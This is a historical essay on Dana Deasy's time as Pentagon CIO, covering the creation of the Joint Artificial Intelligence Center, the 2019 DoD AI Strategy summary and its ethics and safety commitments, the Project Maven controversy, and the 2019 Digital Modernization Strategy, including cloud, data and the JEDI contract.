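# Dana Deasy, the 2018 Pentagon AI Strategy and the 2019 Digital Modernization Strategy

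## How Deasy came to run the Pentagon's AI effort in 2018

Dana Deasy became chief information officer (CIO) of the US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since 2025) in May 2018. Seven weeks later, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan directed Deasy's office to set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to speed up the use of AI across the military. Two plans guided that work. The 2018 DoD Artificial Intelligence Strategy is classified, but the department released a public summary in February 2019. The July 2019 Digital Modernization Strategy was the CIO's plan for all of the department's information technology, including AI, cloud computing, military communications and cybersecurity.

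### Deasy's office and career

The DoD's CIO has a wider job than a company's CIO, who mostly looks after computers and networks. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee that December, Deasy (2018) described himself as the defense secretary's principal adviser on information technology, cybersecurity, navigation and timing signals, the military's use of the radio spectrum, and the communications leaders would use to command nuclear forces. He said he was also responsible for the JAIC's success.

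Deasy came to the Pentagon from corporate life. Early in his career he managed information systems for Rockwell's space shuttle programme, and he was later CIO of General Motors North America, Tyco International and Siemens Americas. He then spent six years as CIO of BP before joining JPMorgan Chase in December 2013, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Picks Former JP Morgan Executive To Be CIO* (2018). At the bank he had a budget of more than $9 billion and over 40,000 technologists. He retired from it in September 2017, according to MeriTalk's *Cloud Veteran Brings Wall Street Smarts to the Battlefield*. The Pentagon post had lacked a permanent holder since February of that year. Cronk's *DoD's New Chief Information Officer Takes Oath* (2018) reported that Deasy took his oath on 7 May 2018 and thanked Patrick Shanahan for thinking he could do the job.

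Deasy described the job offer a year later to the Defense Writers Group (2019), a forum where reporters question officials. He said Defense Secretary James Mattis and Patrick Shanahan had talked to him about readiness and lethality. Technology was a growing part of every programme they cared about, he said, but each military service had its own ideas for using it, and they needed someone to look at the whole and find a "connected course of action". He did not mention AI in this account. His recollection may be shaped by hindsight, since he was about to publish a strategy built on the same idea of connection, but it is consistent with his next assignment, which was to bring together the department's AI work.

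### Project Maven and the Google protest

Those conversations grew out of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which made long-term competition with China and Russia the department's main concern. The strategy said advances in AI would change "the character of war", but the unclassified version gave little detail. Federal News Network highlighted the strategy's promise to invest in AI, including by quickly applying commercial breakthroughs.

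The department already had one such project. On 26 April 2017 Bob Work, then deputy secretary, had created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Drones in the campaign against the Islamic State were producing more video than analysts could watch. The team's founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), set a narrow first task of fielding software to detect objects in the footage, classify them and raise alerts. The team would organise data labelling, build or buy algorithms, find the computing power, and fit the results into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. It was part of the office of the under secretary for intelligence.

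Google was one of the companies doing the work, and many of its employees objected after the news site Gizmodo revealed its involvement in March 2018. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, counted more than 3,100 signatures on an internal letter. Global News printed the letter, in which the signatories wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked the company to cancel the project. Google had earlier said that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported that about a dozen employees resigned in May. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

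Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) put the initial contract at $9 million, though Google had projected growth to $250 million. In the same article, Work replied to the protesters that the software could also save lives, by stopping terrorists before they attacked or by preventing strikes that would hit bystanders. The employees succeeded that time, but Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) described a new Pentagon AI contract that went ahead despite protests inside the company.

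### Author or executor?

Deasy inherited the idea of a central AI office and most of the thinking behind the AI Strategy. GovAI's *JAIC* recounts that in October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary, recommended a central organisation for applied AI research. In autumn 2017 officials in the department's research and engineering office began to survey its AI projects. Mary Miller, who was running part of that office, told Congress in March 2018 that weekly meetings on the subject typically drew more than 150 people from over 40 organisations, and that a plan was emerging from them.

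At that stage the new centre looked likely to go elsewhere. On 12 April, three weeks before Deasy took his oath, Mattis told the House Armed Services Committee that he wanted a joint office to pull the department's AI work together. Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that his own office was creating it, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon launching joint office focused on artificial intelligence* (2018). Griffin had a count of 592 projects with some AI in them, but Defense News quoted him as still asking "who should lead it, where should it be".

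Patrick Shanahan approved the classified AI Strategy in June, and the department sent it to Congress as an annex to the National Defense Strategy. On 27 June he signed the memo that put Deasy in charge of the JAIC. Breaking Defense pointed out that Griffin, a far more prominent champion of AI, had no clearly specified role in it. A plausible reason is that the JAIC was meant to deploy AI on shared data and cloud services, which were already the CIO's responsibility, but that is an inference from the JAIC's design.

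The department had already acted when Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 that summer. Section 238 of the act directed the secretary to produce a strategic plan for developing AI and moving it into operational use. It also required the official with principal responsibility for coordinating AI to complete a study. According to the preface to *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, the JAIC's director asked RAND in December to help with that study. Section 238 therefore did not create the JAIC, but it did shape it. In his testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (not to be confused with Patrick Shanahan), who had led Maven and became the JAIC's first director, told senators that his staff had drawn on the section's wording to frame the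 JAIC's roles.

Brendan McCord has the best claim to have written the AI Strategy. A former submariner, he was head of machine learning at the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's Silicon Valley outpost, and had helped manage Google's part of Maven. The podcast Eye on AI introduced him in 2019 as the man who wrote the strategy. Brookings calls him "an author", which is probably safer given how many people Miller involved. McCord's account begins with the survey, which had found more than 600 active AI projects in the department, each with its own way of managing data, writing software, buying and fielding. The strategy was to let these scattered projects continue on a common foundation, starting with a few large efforts that would build it. McCord agreed with his interviewer that the JAIC came out of the strategy.

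So Deasy carried out a strategy that was already being drafted at least six months before he arrived, though he may well have commented on late drafts in his first weeks. His own wording makes this a little less clear. In 2019 he told reporters "We created this concept" about the JAIC's National Mission Initiatives, although the term was already in the memo that gave him the job. "We" may simply have meant the department. His written testimony isn't very personal either. McCord had called AI an "enabling layer" in a July 2018 briefing, which Ferdinando (2018) covered in *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board*. Deasy used the phrase in December, and Jack Shanahan used it again the following March, along with whole paragraphs that match Deasy's almost word for word. Deasy's spoken answers are a better guide to what he himself thought.

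### The design of the JAIC

The June memo set the JAIC four tasks, which the law firm Covington (2018) summarised for contractors. It was to launch large AI projects on urgent problems that the services shared; build a common foundation of data, tools and expertise; work with industry and other partners; and help write standards for developing AI. Deasy had 30 days to propose a first list of projects for launch within 90. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) observed that this was his second big assignment in weeks, since he was already in charge of JEDI, the department's planned general-purpose cloud contract.

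The department had told Congress that the JAIC would cost about $1.7 billion over six years, Futurism reported, but by February 2019 the center had received less than $90 million, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). Work, who welcomed the JAIC, had called its initial funding "quite modest" and wished it had come sooner.

Deasy explained the design to the House subcommittee on 11 December 2018. Some of its members were wary. James Langevin, the senior Democrat, recalled complaining in June about the department's "disjointed, ad hoc" approach to AI policy, but said it had improved since.

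Deasy divided AI projects into two kinds. A National Mission Initiative addressed a pressing problem that several services shared and none could solve alone. The JAIC would normally lead it, with a team of its own staff and experts on rotation from elsewhere in the department. A Component Mission Initiative addressed a problem specific to one service or agency, which would run the project while the JAIC helped with tools, cloud services, advice and contacts in industry.

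He named four early initiatives. The first, called "perception", aimed to process surveillance data faster and more accurately, and would include Maven's work. The second was meant to predict equipment failures, starting with H-60 helicopters. The third would use AI in disaster relief to find victims and decide where to send help more quickly. The fourth, called "cyber sensemaking", aimed to detect skilled intruders on the department's networks.

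Deasy wanted every early project to also produce parts of the common foundation, which helps explain why a military AI centre took on disaster relief. Finding the edge of a wildfire requires software to analyse video and still images of very large areas, and in February 2019 he told reporters that much of this would be "applicable elsewhere" in the department. The project also reused tools from Maven. It probably helped, months after the Google affair, that few engineers would refuse to do this work. In testimony, Deasy called it "inspiring" and stressed the chance to bring in industry and universities.

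Basic research stayed with Griffin's office and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) rather than going to the JAIC. DARPA funds risky long-term work and had announced $2 billion for AI over five years. Griffin's deputy, Lisa Porter, testified beside Deasy that the JAIC handled near-term work, the Defense Innovation Unit looked for commercial products that might be useful in the next year or two, and DARPA looked further out (hearing transcript, House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, 2019).

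Porter was also the more cautious of the two witnesses about the technology. She said the AI systems of 2018 needed huge amounts of labelled data, did badly on data unlike their training data, could not show how they reached their results, and were easy to fool. She described researchers who had put tape on a stop sign and made an AI system read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. She hoped the JAIC would find out where systems failed by putting them into use, and report the failures to researchers.

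### The $15 million rule

The JAIC's formal authority over the services' and agencies' AI projects rested on one rule in Patrick Shanahan's memo. It required them to coordinate with the CIO on any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year, a threshold the department would review annually. FedScoop described this as a requirement for the JAIC to vet such projects first, which sounds like a veto.

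Deasy had described a weaker role to Congress, writing that the JAIC would coordinate the projects but control neither their execution nor the services' money for them. It would "start to ensure" that they used common tools, managed data well, tested rigorously and followed shared technical standards. He did not say in his testimony what would happen if a service declined. He expected the JAIC to take a greater role in the services' programmes over time, "when properly resourced".

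In the meantime, Deasy was relying on teams to choose the JAIC's tools voluntarily. He told reporters in February 2019 that anyone building an AI system needs tools, processes and infrastructure, and that the JAIC would succeed if teams could start faster with its versions than by building their own. That is a sensible approach for an office without control over budgets, but it depends on common tools, most of which did not exist in December 2018. When Langevin asked about access to public data sets, Deasy replied that it was "too early".

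### Culture and the startup

Deasy closed his testimony with a list of what the JAIC needed to succeed. It included cloud computing, skilled people, and good relations with the services, the research office and industry. The last item was a culture more literate in data and computing, readier to experiment, and "comfortable deriving advantage from risk". He wrote that the department's old habits were especially visible because the JAIC was in effect a startup inside the DoD. He cited earlier bodies that had worked in a similar way under wartime pressure, including Maven and the organisation the department set up to counter roadside bombs.

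When members questioned him, Deasy said people often asked what had struck him most on arriving from the private sector. His answer was "clock speed", by which he meant how fast an organisation can take something up or drop it and move on. His main example was purchasing rules, which he thought would have to change. The rules required officials to define the end state of a project a year or two ahead, while he was trying to define it for the next 90 or 120 days, test a product, and go back to the market if it fell short.

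The startup had about 30 people in December 2018. Ten had recently come from the services, and Deasy planned to pair them with experienced data scientists and then send them back to spread what they had learned. MeriTalk reported that he also expected to open three or four sites near major universities. In a written reply after the hearing, he estimated that the department as a whole should have several thousand people with specialist AI skills.

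## The AI Strategy published in February 2019

On 12 February 2019, the Department of Defense published a 17-page summary of its classified AI strategy, a day after President Donald Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. Deasy and Jack Shanahan presented the summary to reporters at the Pentagon. The classified version was by then eight months old and the JAIC had been working for months, so parts of the summary described work that had already begun.

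The department defined AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally take human intelligence. Its examples included spotting patterns, making predictions and taking action, either in software alone or through an autonomous physical machine. This definition is so broad that it covers programs that follow hand-written rules as well as those that learn from data, which makes the department's counts of some 600 AI projects hard to interpret. Deasy had told the House subcommittee in December that some of them turned out to be more "business analytics" than machine learning.

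The strategy had five lines of work. The department would deploy AI systems on important missions, build a common foundation for its AI projects, train and recruit a workforce, work with companies, universities and allies, and lead in military ethics and AI safety. Some of the most concrete promises concerned training and partnerships. Senior leaders would learn what AI could do for defense and how to allocate money to it, mid-level leaders would learn to direct projects, and technical staff would study the technology itself. Companies would get a single portal with contacts and topics of interest. University researchers would get steadier long-term funding, partly so that they would keep teaching.

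The department also gave four examples of what it would use AI for:

- helping commanders understand a situation and compare courses of action, for instance by analysing images
- warning the operators of aircraft, ships and vehicles about hidden dangers
- predicting which parts will fail, and stocking spares to match
- taking over repetitive office work, with people supervising

Only the third mentioned specific equipment. The Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit were already building prototypes for the E-3 Sentry, F-16 and F-35 aircraft and the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019) said the strategy "avoids specifics".

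None of the four examples is a weapon, but Deasy didn't treat the list as a limit. At the February briefing, he told reporters that he wanted the JAIC to support everything the department needed, including "lethality", FedScoop reported. A month later, former deputy secretary Bob Work was blunter, saying the department was "absolutely unapologetic" about pursuing AI-enabled weapons because China was "all in" on the competition, according to Defense One (2019).

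### The common foundation

The department expected the most important uses of AI to come from experiments at the "forward edge", meaning from troops and other users far from headquarters and laboratories. One reason was its faith in the inventiveness of American forces. Another was that a new technology brings new kinds of error as well as improvements to a complicated job, and the people doing the job are well placed to notice both. The JAIC was therefore supposed to involve users in development from the start and pass what they learned straight to researchers.

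But a helicopter maintenance crew needs data, software, and computers to act on a good idea. The common foundation was meant to supply these through shared data, reusable tools, technical standards, and cloud and "edge" services. Edge services put computing power close to the user, which matters for a unit with a poor connection.

Deasy gave the Defense Writers Group a worked example in June 2019. The JAIC wanted to improve readiness, but that goal was far too vague for an algorithm, so its staff narrowed the problem first to the H-60 Black Hawk helicopter and then to engine trouble caused by sand. They released a first version to Special Operations Command and moved on to the Army, learning that the services had not always collected equipment data in the same way. Deasy wanted the JAIC to turn this experience into tools for every stage of a project, from taking in, labelling and cleaning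 data to testing and releasing an algorithm. He said success would mean that a service could use the same tools on a problem unique to it.

Security was another reason to share. Greg Allen, the JAIC's chief of strategy, said in *How the U.S. military thinks about AI*, an episode of the podcast Practical AI, that security processes can slow software development. The JAIC responded with an environment that had the same kinds of tools commercial developers use, already hardened against attack and adapted to the department's security policies.

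It took a long time to build. *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative* (Vergun, 2020) reports that Deasy was still describing the JAIC as laying the groundwork for it in September 2020. So for at least the first year and a half after the summary came out, users at the forward edge had to experiment without much of what the strategy said they needed.

### Safety commitments

The department's first promise on safety was to write principles for the ethical and safe use of AI in defense, after consulting academics, companies and experts abroad. It had already given the job to the Defense Innovation Board, whose recommendations were due that summer. The department kept this promise in 2020, when it adopted a set of principles.

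The promises about research are harder to judge. The department said it would fund work on AI systems that have fewer accidents, behave more predictably, show less bias, and resist hacking and "spoofing" (feeding a system inputs designed to fool it). It would also "pioneer" new methods of testing and evaluation, verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). An outsider could check whether the department funded this research, but the summary sets no error rate that a system must meet before it is used and names no official who could stop a system that failed its tests.

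The commitment on explainable AI has the same weakness. The department promised to continue funding research into systems whose users can understand the basis for their outputs, and DARPA was already funding some of that research. Whether the department kept this research promise can be checked, but it did not promise to field only explainable systems.

The strategy's vaguest commitment concerns "emergent effects", which may be the hardest problem it addresses. These are behaviours that arise when two or more systems interact, even if each worked properly in its own tests. For example, two opposing automated defences might react to each other faster than their operators could follow. The department expected interactions between systems to be common in military settings, but it promised only to "consider" their effects.

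The most specific rules came from an existing policy, Directive 3000.09 of 2012, on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, a clear interface and proper training. An inspector could ask to see a weapon's test and training records, but would find it much harder to establish whether the level of human judgment was "appropriate", a word the summary does not define. The Center for Public Integrity, in *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*, called the policy vague and complained that the department had not defined precisely when AI was safe to use.

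PBS pointed out in *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that the directive covers automated weapons but not other uses of AI. Software that only searches aerial images for possible targets would probably fall outside it. The strategy's public summary contains no rule as broad as the one Defense One reported, which would require that human operators be able to override any decision by a military AI system.

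At the February briefing, Jack Shanahan tried to calm fears about autonomous weapons by saying that the department was "nowhere close" to full autonomy and that a human is always held accountable for the use of a weapon. Two days later, Human Rights Watch wrote in *Deadly US Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the ethical promises "ring hollow" while the United States refused to negotiate a treaty on fully autonomous weapons. It considered the 2012 directive already weak and feared that officials would replace it with something weaker.

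The summary only partly addresses this. The department said it would promote global guidelines for military AI through talks with other armed forces, allies, companies and academics. Guidelines can influence behaviour, but they would not bind the United States or anyone else, and the campaigners wanted binding rules. Their worry about the directive has since gained some support. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), reported that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had apparently removed the human-judgment requirement.

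Another dispute was over the department's claim that AI could reduce civilian casualties by making military assessments more accurate and strikes more precise. *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry* (2019), an article in the disarmament magazine The Ploughshares Monitor, replied that precision does not determine whom a government decides to attack, and cited the Saudi-led coalition's 2018 bombing of a school bus in Yemen. The department answered that it would obey the law of war and use AI to give commanders a better picture of where non-combatants are. That could help a commander who might otherwise mistake civilians for fighters, but not where the choice of target is itself the problem. The summary cites no evidence on how often either happens.

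### China, Russia and the American lead

The department's main argument for moving quickly was that other countries, "particularly China and Russia", were investing heavily in military AI, including in uses that raised questions about international norms and human rights. It said these investments threatened to erode American advantages and destabilise the international order, so the United States and its allies had to adopt AI as well.

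The 2018 AI Strategy predicted four consequences if the armed forces failed to adopt AI. American forces would be left with old systems that were irrelevant to defending the country. Alliances would lose cohesion. Access to markets would shrink, and American living standards would suffer. Societies built on individual freedom would face growing challenges. The first follows fairly directly if AI matters as much in war as the department believed. The third depends on several more steps, and the department did not explain how slow adoption of AI by its armed forces would reduce the country's access to markets.

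The summary gives no evidence for these claims, such as spending figures for China or Russia or the names of their weapons or programmes. The classified version may have included more, and some evidence was already public. The Center for Public Integrity noted that China's State Council had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a domestic industry worth $150 billion.

Allen later made a fuller case on Practical AI, saying that Chinese strategists saw AI as a "leapfrog" technology that might let China overtake the United States without first matching its jet engines and aircraft carriers. Chinese manufacturers were also advertising weapons that could use lethal force on their own. He was much less impressed by Russia. Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Allen saw no clear path for Russia to take the lead and noted that it ranked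 low in research and investment. The summary does not distinguish between the two countries in this way.

Deasy's written testimony to Congress two months earlier contained nearly the same passage, including the warning that foreign investments "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages". He was probably borrowing from the strategy, which dated from June 2018. He left out the clause about norms and human rights, and the four consequences of failing to adopt AI. He also wrote that the Department of Defense had to adopt AI, where the summary has "The United States". His version is mostly about military advantage, while the published summary also describes a contest between political systems.

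At the December hearing, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Elise Stefanik, asked whether the United States was already falling behind. Lisa Porter, testifying beside Deasy, said it was ahead but in danger of losing its lead. She cited the strength of American universities, decades of public research funding, and companies that quickly turned research into products. Asked how the department would protect its AI work from Chinese hackers, Deasy said AI itself could help by spotting unusual patterns on a network before intruders got data out.

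He sounded more urgent in February. "We do not have time to waste," he told reporters, warning against giving adversaries a long-term advantage, according to FedScoop. He said Russia and China were modernising their forces with "substantial funding for AI capabilities", according to MilitarySpot's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), but neither report gives a figure from him. That same morning James Inhofe, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had said that both countries were already ahead. Even so, Inhofe told reporters that other things had to come before AI, and quoted the Army's chief of staff as saying that adversaries' artillery outranged and outgunned the Army's, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

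Deasy disagreed with Inhofe about who was ahead. When a reporter at the Defense Writers Group asked him in June whether the United States dominated AI, he said the country was still in "a clear leadership position". He acknowledged that people could compare how much each country spent, but he put more weight on talent, universities and startups. He added that other countries were growing stronger every day.

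That is compatible with what he said in February, since a country can lead and still need to hurry. But the lead he described belonged to the nation as a whole, and mostly to its universities and companies. That lead reveals little about how well the armed forces were using AI, which was the problem the strategy was supposed to solve. When the reporter asked what the Pentagon itself needed to do, Deasy praised American universities again, then said that the department would have to "accelerate faster" and that the JAIC was supposed to help by using the department's scale.

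Later in the session, a reporter from TASS, the Russian state news agency, asked whether the United States was open to limits on AI weapons and whether it was at least discussing them with its European allies. Deasy replied that his expertise was in technology and that he was not well versed in policy towards Russia. He pointed to the Defense Innovation Board, which was holding public sessions on the ethics of AI and considering whether existing policies were enough. When the reporter asked about preliminary discussions of arms control inside the government, Deasy said he was not in a position to share where that conversation stood. He said the board's work "could very well lead" to such questions, but that it would be inappropriate to speculate.

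Deasy's answer was reasonable for a chief information officer, but it left the question open. The board could recommend principles for the department's own conduct, which is very different from negotiating limits with Russia. Deasy did not mention the summary's promise to promote global guidelines, which was the closest the department had come to publishing an answer.

### Silicon Valley, speed and data

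Many early readers saw the summary as an appeal to technology companies. The Axios article *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* compared parts of it to a startup's pitch to investors. Larry Lewis, who studied military AI at the research organisation CNA, told Axios that the department was taking a strong stance that AI had virtuous uses in war, such as reducing civilian casualties. Axios thought the emphasis on ethics, safety and transparency would make tech workers less wary after the protests over Project Maven. It also noted the summary's stark language on China, which Trump's executive order of the previous day had not named.

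Deasy told reporters in February that he had seen no evidence the department was "missing out" when a company declined to take part. This is a little hard to reconcile with the summary, in which the department said American companies and universities were at the forefront of AI and called strong partners crucial.

*NSI Experts Weigh In* (2019), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, collected four responses. Jamil Jaffer, the institute's founder, was the most positive. He thought the JAIC's clear role, the pilot projects and the partnerships with companies were likely to produce results soon. Harold Moss, of the internet company Akamai, liked the plan to use AI to assist people, which he thought would avoid disruption. But he said partners would need enforceable rules on privacy and security before they trusted the department with their data. Adam Pearlman, a former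 Pentagon lawyer, saw the timing of the two documents as a sign of good coordination within the government. He also stressed how much the department needed the largest technology companies, which had close to $600 billion in cash and huge data sets.

Bryson Bort, who ran a cybersecurity company, was more doubtful. He saw a conflict between working slowly through ethical questions and urging people to produce transformative technology by experimenting in the field. He added that the department had historically struggled with fast, iterative software development because of its contracts, culture and technical limits. Charlotte Stanton of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point about ethics and speed to Axios.

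Deasy's answer was to do both at once. He said the JAIC had plenty of setting up to do while the Defense Innovation Board worked through the big questions. That was defensible because the first projects, maintenance and wildfires, raised few of the hard ethical questions. But his approach postponed the conflict Bort described more than it resolved it, because the JAIC was building tools for reuse throughout the department, including eventually in combat.

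Several experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, were more immediately concerned about money. In CNAS's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), Paul Scharre welcomed the prominence of ethics and safety but called the strategy "unexecutable" without sufficient funding. Neither the summary nor the executive order proposed new money. Work wrote in the same collection that the government's AI efforts were still separate, and that the real benefit would come only when they formed a coherent national plan.

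The most practical objection was about data. Deasy had predicted in December that data would be the problem "hitting us over and over again" as the JAIC released its first applications. *There's a Big Obstacle to the Pentagon's New Strategy to Speed AI* (2019), a Defense One article republished by Government Executive, illustrated the problem. Algorithms increasingly came from private companies, and the department's distinctive contribution was its data, which was often hard to get. Lieutenant Colonel Dave Harden, of the Air Force's innovation office AFWERX, described a "wild goose chase" for maintenance data. On one project, he had people travelling around the country with 10-terabyte hard drives to collect it, but the database turned out not to contain what they needed.

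Data ownership was also unsettled. In December, Representative James Langevin had asked Deasy what he was doing to make sure the department owned the data it collected. Deasy talked about data standards, and Langevin told him he hadn't answered the question. Deasy then said the department would have to settle ownership case by case and develop policy from there. By February, Jack Shanahan was firmer, saying, "The government owns the government's data." Government Executive asked who would own a stream that mixed government data with a company's own.

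Harden thought that even good data would not be enough. An algorithm might show that an aircraft battery does not need its routine replacement because the plane has spent years parked in the Alaskan cold, but the maintenance crew would still have a procedure requiring them to replace it. Harden called changing such procedures the "billion-dollar question" for the department and said the department had not solved it.

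## The Digital Modernization Strategy of July 2019

The Department of Defense's *DoD Digital Modernization Strategy* (2019), Deasy's second plan, was much broader than the first. Its 72 pages cover all of the department's information technology for fiscal years 2019 to 2023. The department had budgeted more than $46.4 billion for that technology in fiscal 2019, and was running about ten thousand systems, thousands of data centres and millions of computers and other devices. The White House budget office requires agencies to produce such a plan, and this one replaced a 2014 version.

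Deasy's four priorities were cybersecurity, AI, cloud computing, and command, control and communications (C3), the systems by which commanders direct forces and exchange information. The plan also has four goals: to innovate for competitive advantage, to make information technology more efficient, to strengthen cybersecurity, and to develop a skilled workforce. Because the priorities are mostly technologies and the goals are purposes, the same technology can appear under several goals. Under these goals, the plan lists 27 objectives and 140 "strategy elements". The department defined the elements as near-term, measurable activities but set no deadline for any of them.

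The strategy's signature date is uncertain. Its change history lists a signed version of 5 June 2019, but on 25 June Deasy told the Defense Writers Group that he believed it would finally be signed "this week". The cover still reads "Version 0.9", so staff may have filled in the history before anyone signed, which would put the signature in late June. The release date is clearer. The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases Digital Modernization Strategy* (2019) gives Friday, 12 July. FedTech's *DOD Releases Digital Modernization Strategy* (2019) dates the announcement to Monday, 15 July, when the department publicised the strategy.

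### Where AI sits in the plan

The first objective of the first goal is to establish the JAIC. The department divided this into six elements:

- set up the JAIC and begin operations
- form partnerships with industry, universities and partner nations
- build and maintain the common foundation
- lead the department in AI planning, policy, oversight, ethics and safety
- deliver AI for important missions, through National and Component Mission Initiatives and "Smart Automation Initiatives"
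- "assure" or certify the algorithms, data and models developed for the JAIC's projects

The first element was largely done. In December 2018 Deasy had told nearly 400 companies that the JAIC was "open for business". The last element, certification, could have filled a gap in the AI Strategy, whose public summary had named no official who could stop a system that failed its tests. But the department did not say what a model would have to achieve to pass, or what would happen to one that failed. The element also covers only the JAIC's own work, so a service that built an AI system without the JAIC would not need the certificate.

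AI is also the first entry in an appendix that briefly surveys 16 promising technologies, including blockchain and fibre-optic cabling. The appendix's footnotes credit the website HowStuffWorks for part of the passage on quantum computing. In the AI entry, the department wrote that whoever exploits AI's potential fastest "will accrue a significant military advantage", but offered no evidence. The claim is plausible if the systems work, but a force that fields unreliable AI first could also be the first to suffer from it. In the sentence after this claim, the department asked for "a strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety" without discussing how that might affect the speed of adoption.

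### How the four priorities depend on each other

The strategy lists cybersecurity first, but Deasy usually explained the priorities in a different order. Two months into the job, he listed them "in order of integration" as cloud, AI, C3 and cyber, according to Ferdinando's *DOD IT efforts focus on warfighter, competitive edge*. He kept to that order when the strategy came out, according to Vergun's *Digital Modernization to Benefit Warfighters, DOD CIO Says* (2019).

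**Cloud.** An enterprise cloud is a pool of storage and computing power that the whole department can share. Training an algorithm takes a lot of both, and a cloud lets a project draw on them when it needs them. "For AI across DOD, enterprise cloud is existential," Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, told reporters in August 2019, according to *DOD Cloud Has Leading Uses For Warfighter, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2019). He said that AI would remain a series of small, isolated projects without it, and that an enterprise cloud would let the department update its AI everywhere in hours, a job that might otherwise take six months or a year. His argument was about scale, since individual projects could manage without JEDI. The JAIC had released its first helicopter algorithm before anyone had won the contract.

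In his December 2018 testimony, Deasy had called AI and cloud adoption "mutually dependent". He expected the JAIC's early projects to help the cloud by testing its design, and the strategy proposed using AI to help automate cloud security. By June 2019 he was describing a one-way dependence, telling the Defense Writers Group that AI was "completely dependent upon the roll-out of an enterprise cloud". That seems closer to the truth, since a cloud can run without AI. AI's dependence on the cloud meant the JAIC's larger ambitions required a contract the department had not yet awarded.

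**Data.** Storing records in the cloud does little for AI if nobody can find or combine them. The Department of Defense admitted that standardised data tags, the labels that tell people and software what a record contains, "do not currently exist", and that it had no search tool that could find important data across its networks. It wrote that the benefits of AI, cloud migration and its other objectives depended on fixing this. Even so, the objective on data has only two elements, compared with nine for the cloud, and the department left much of the work to the separate communities that owned the data, such as logistics and health care.

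The H-60 Black Hawk project shows why tags matter. The helicopter suited a National Mission Initiative because all the services flew it and had the same trouble with sand in the engines. Deasy told Congress in December 2018 that there was "sufficient data available to train algorithms" for it. But by June 2019, after a first version had been released to Special Operations Command, he was describing the mismatched records that the JAIC found when it moved on to the Army.

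Both of Deasy's statements can be true. One command may well have had enough data to train an algorithm, while the next command's records still needed a lot of work before the same algorithm could use them. If one service logs a fault as sand damage and another logs it as a loss of engine power, for example, somebody has to match the two records. Moving them to one cloud doesn't do that. Deasy said the differences had not surprised his team. In written answers that October, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Dana Deasy* (2019), he called the first results from Special Operations Command "promising" but gave no figures for engines saved or failures predicted.

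An algorithm's results also have to reach the people who need them, often over poor connections or while an enemy is jamming signals. For command, control and communications (C3), the strategy therefore included new tactical radios, satellite communications, alternatives to GPS, and better links for data from surveillance aircraft. Shanahan said that local equipment connected to JEDI would keep working when cut off from the rest of the cloud.

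Data also has to travel in the other direction. In Defense One's *3-Star General* (2019), Shanahan said that as troops in Afghanistan used new AI tools more, they both needed and collected more data. One task force was collecting "enormously important" information but had no simple way to share it with another part of the country. He asked reporters to imagine the same difficulty in a much faster war in the Pacific.

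**Cybersecurity.** The last priority was meant to protect the others, and it became more important as the department put more of its data in shared systems. The department acknowledged that commercial clouds carry risks because "we do not control the infrastructure" and because it might learn of a breach late. It was exploring "zero trust" security, which assumes that an intruder is already inside and checks every user and device before granting access. It also wrote that adversaries were stealing information from contractors' networks so that they could "kill, counter, or clone" American weapons before the military received them.

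The plan included the Joint Regional Security Stacks, about 50 standard sets of equipment for inspecting network traffic, which the department had called the "centerpiece" of its regional defences. By October, Deasy had paused their rollout until they became reliable enough.

Linking the priorities in this way made the plan more coherent, but a delay in one could hold up the rest. Deasy told the Defense Writers Group that both the JAIC and JEDI needed "to be successful" because the services had built their own plans around the department's shared systems. He worried most about a further delay to JEDI, which would lead commands to go back to building their own clouds. When a reporter asked about a contingency plan, he said that would be "a sad outcome" and that he couldn't yet describe what he would do instead.

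### The argument over a single cloud vendor

JEDI could be worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and the department intended to award all of it to one company. Competitors including Oracle and IBM had lobbied defense leaders and Congress against this, Defense One reported. They said the requirements favored Amazon Web Services, and proposed a network of smaller clouds. They had a commercial interest in splitting the contract, but their objection could still be valid, since a customer with one supplier can find it expensive to leave.

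By the summer of 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft were still competing for the contract. In July a federal claims court cleared the way for a single-vendor award, but on 18 July President Trump said he was getting "tremendous complaints" about the contract. Mark Esper, the new defense secretary, announced a review on 1 August.

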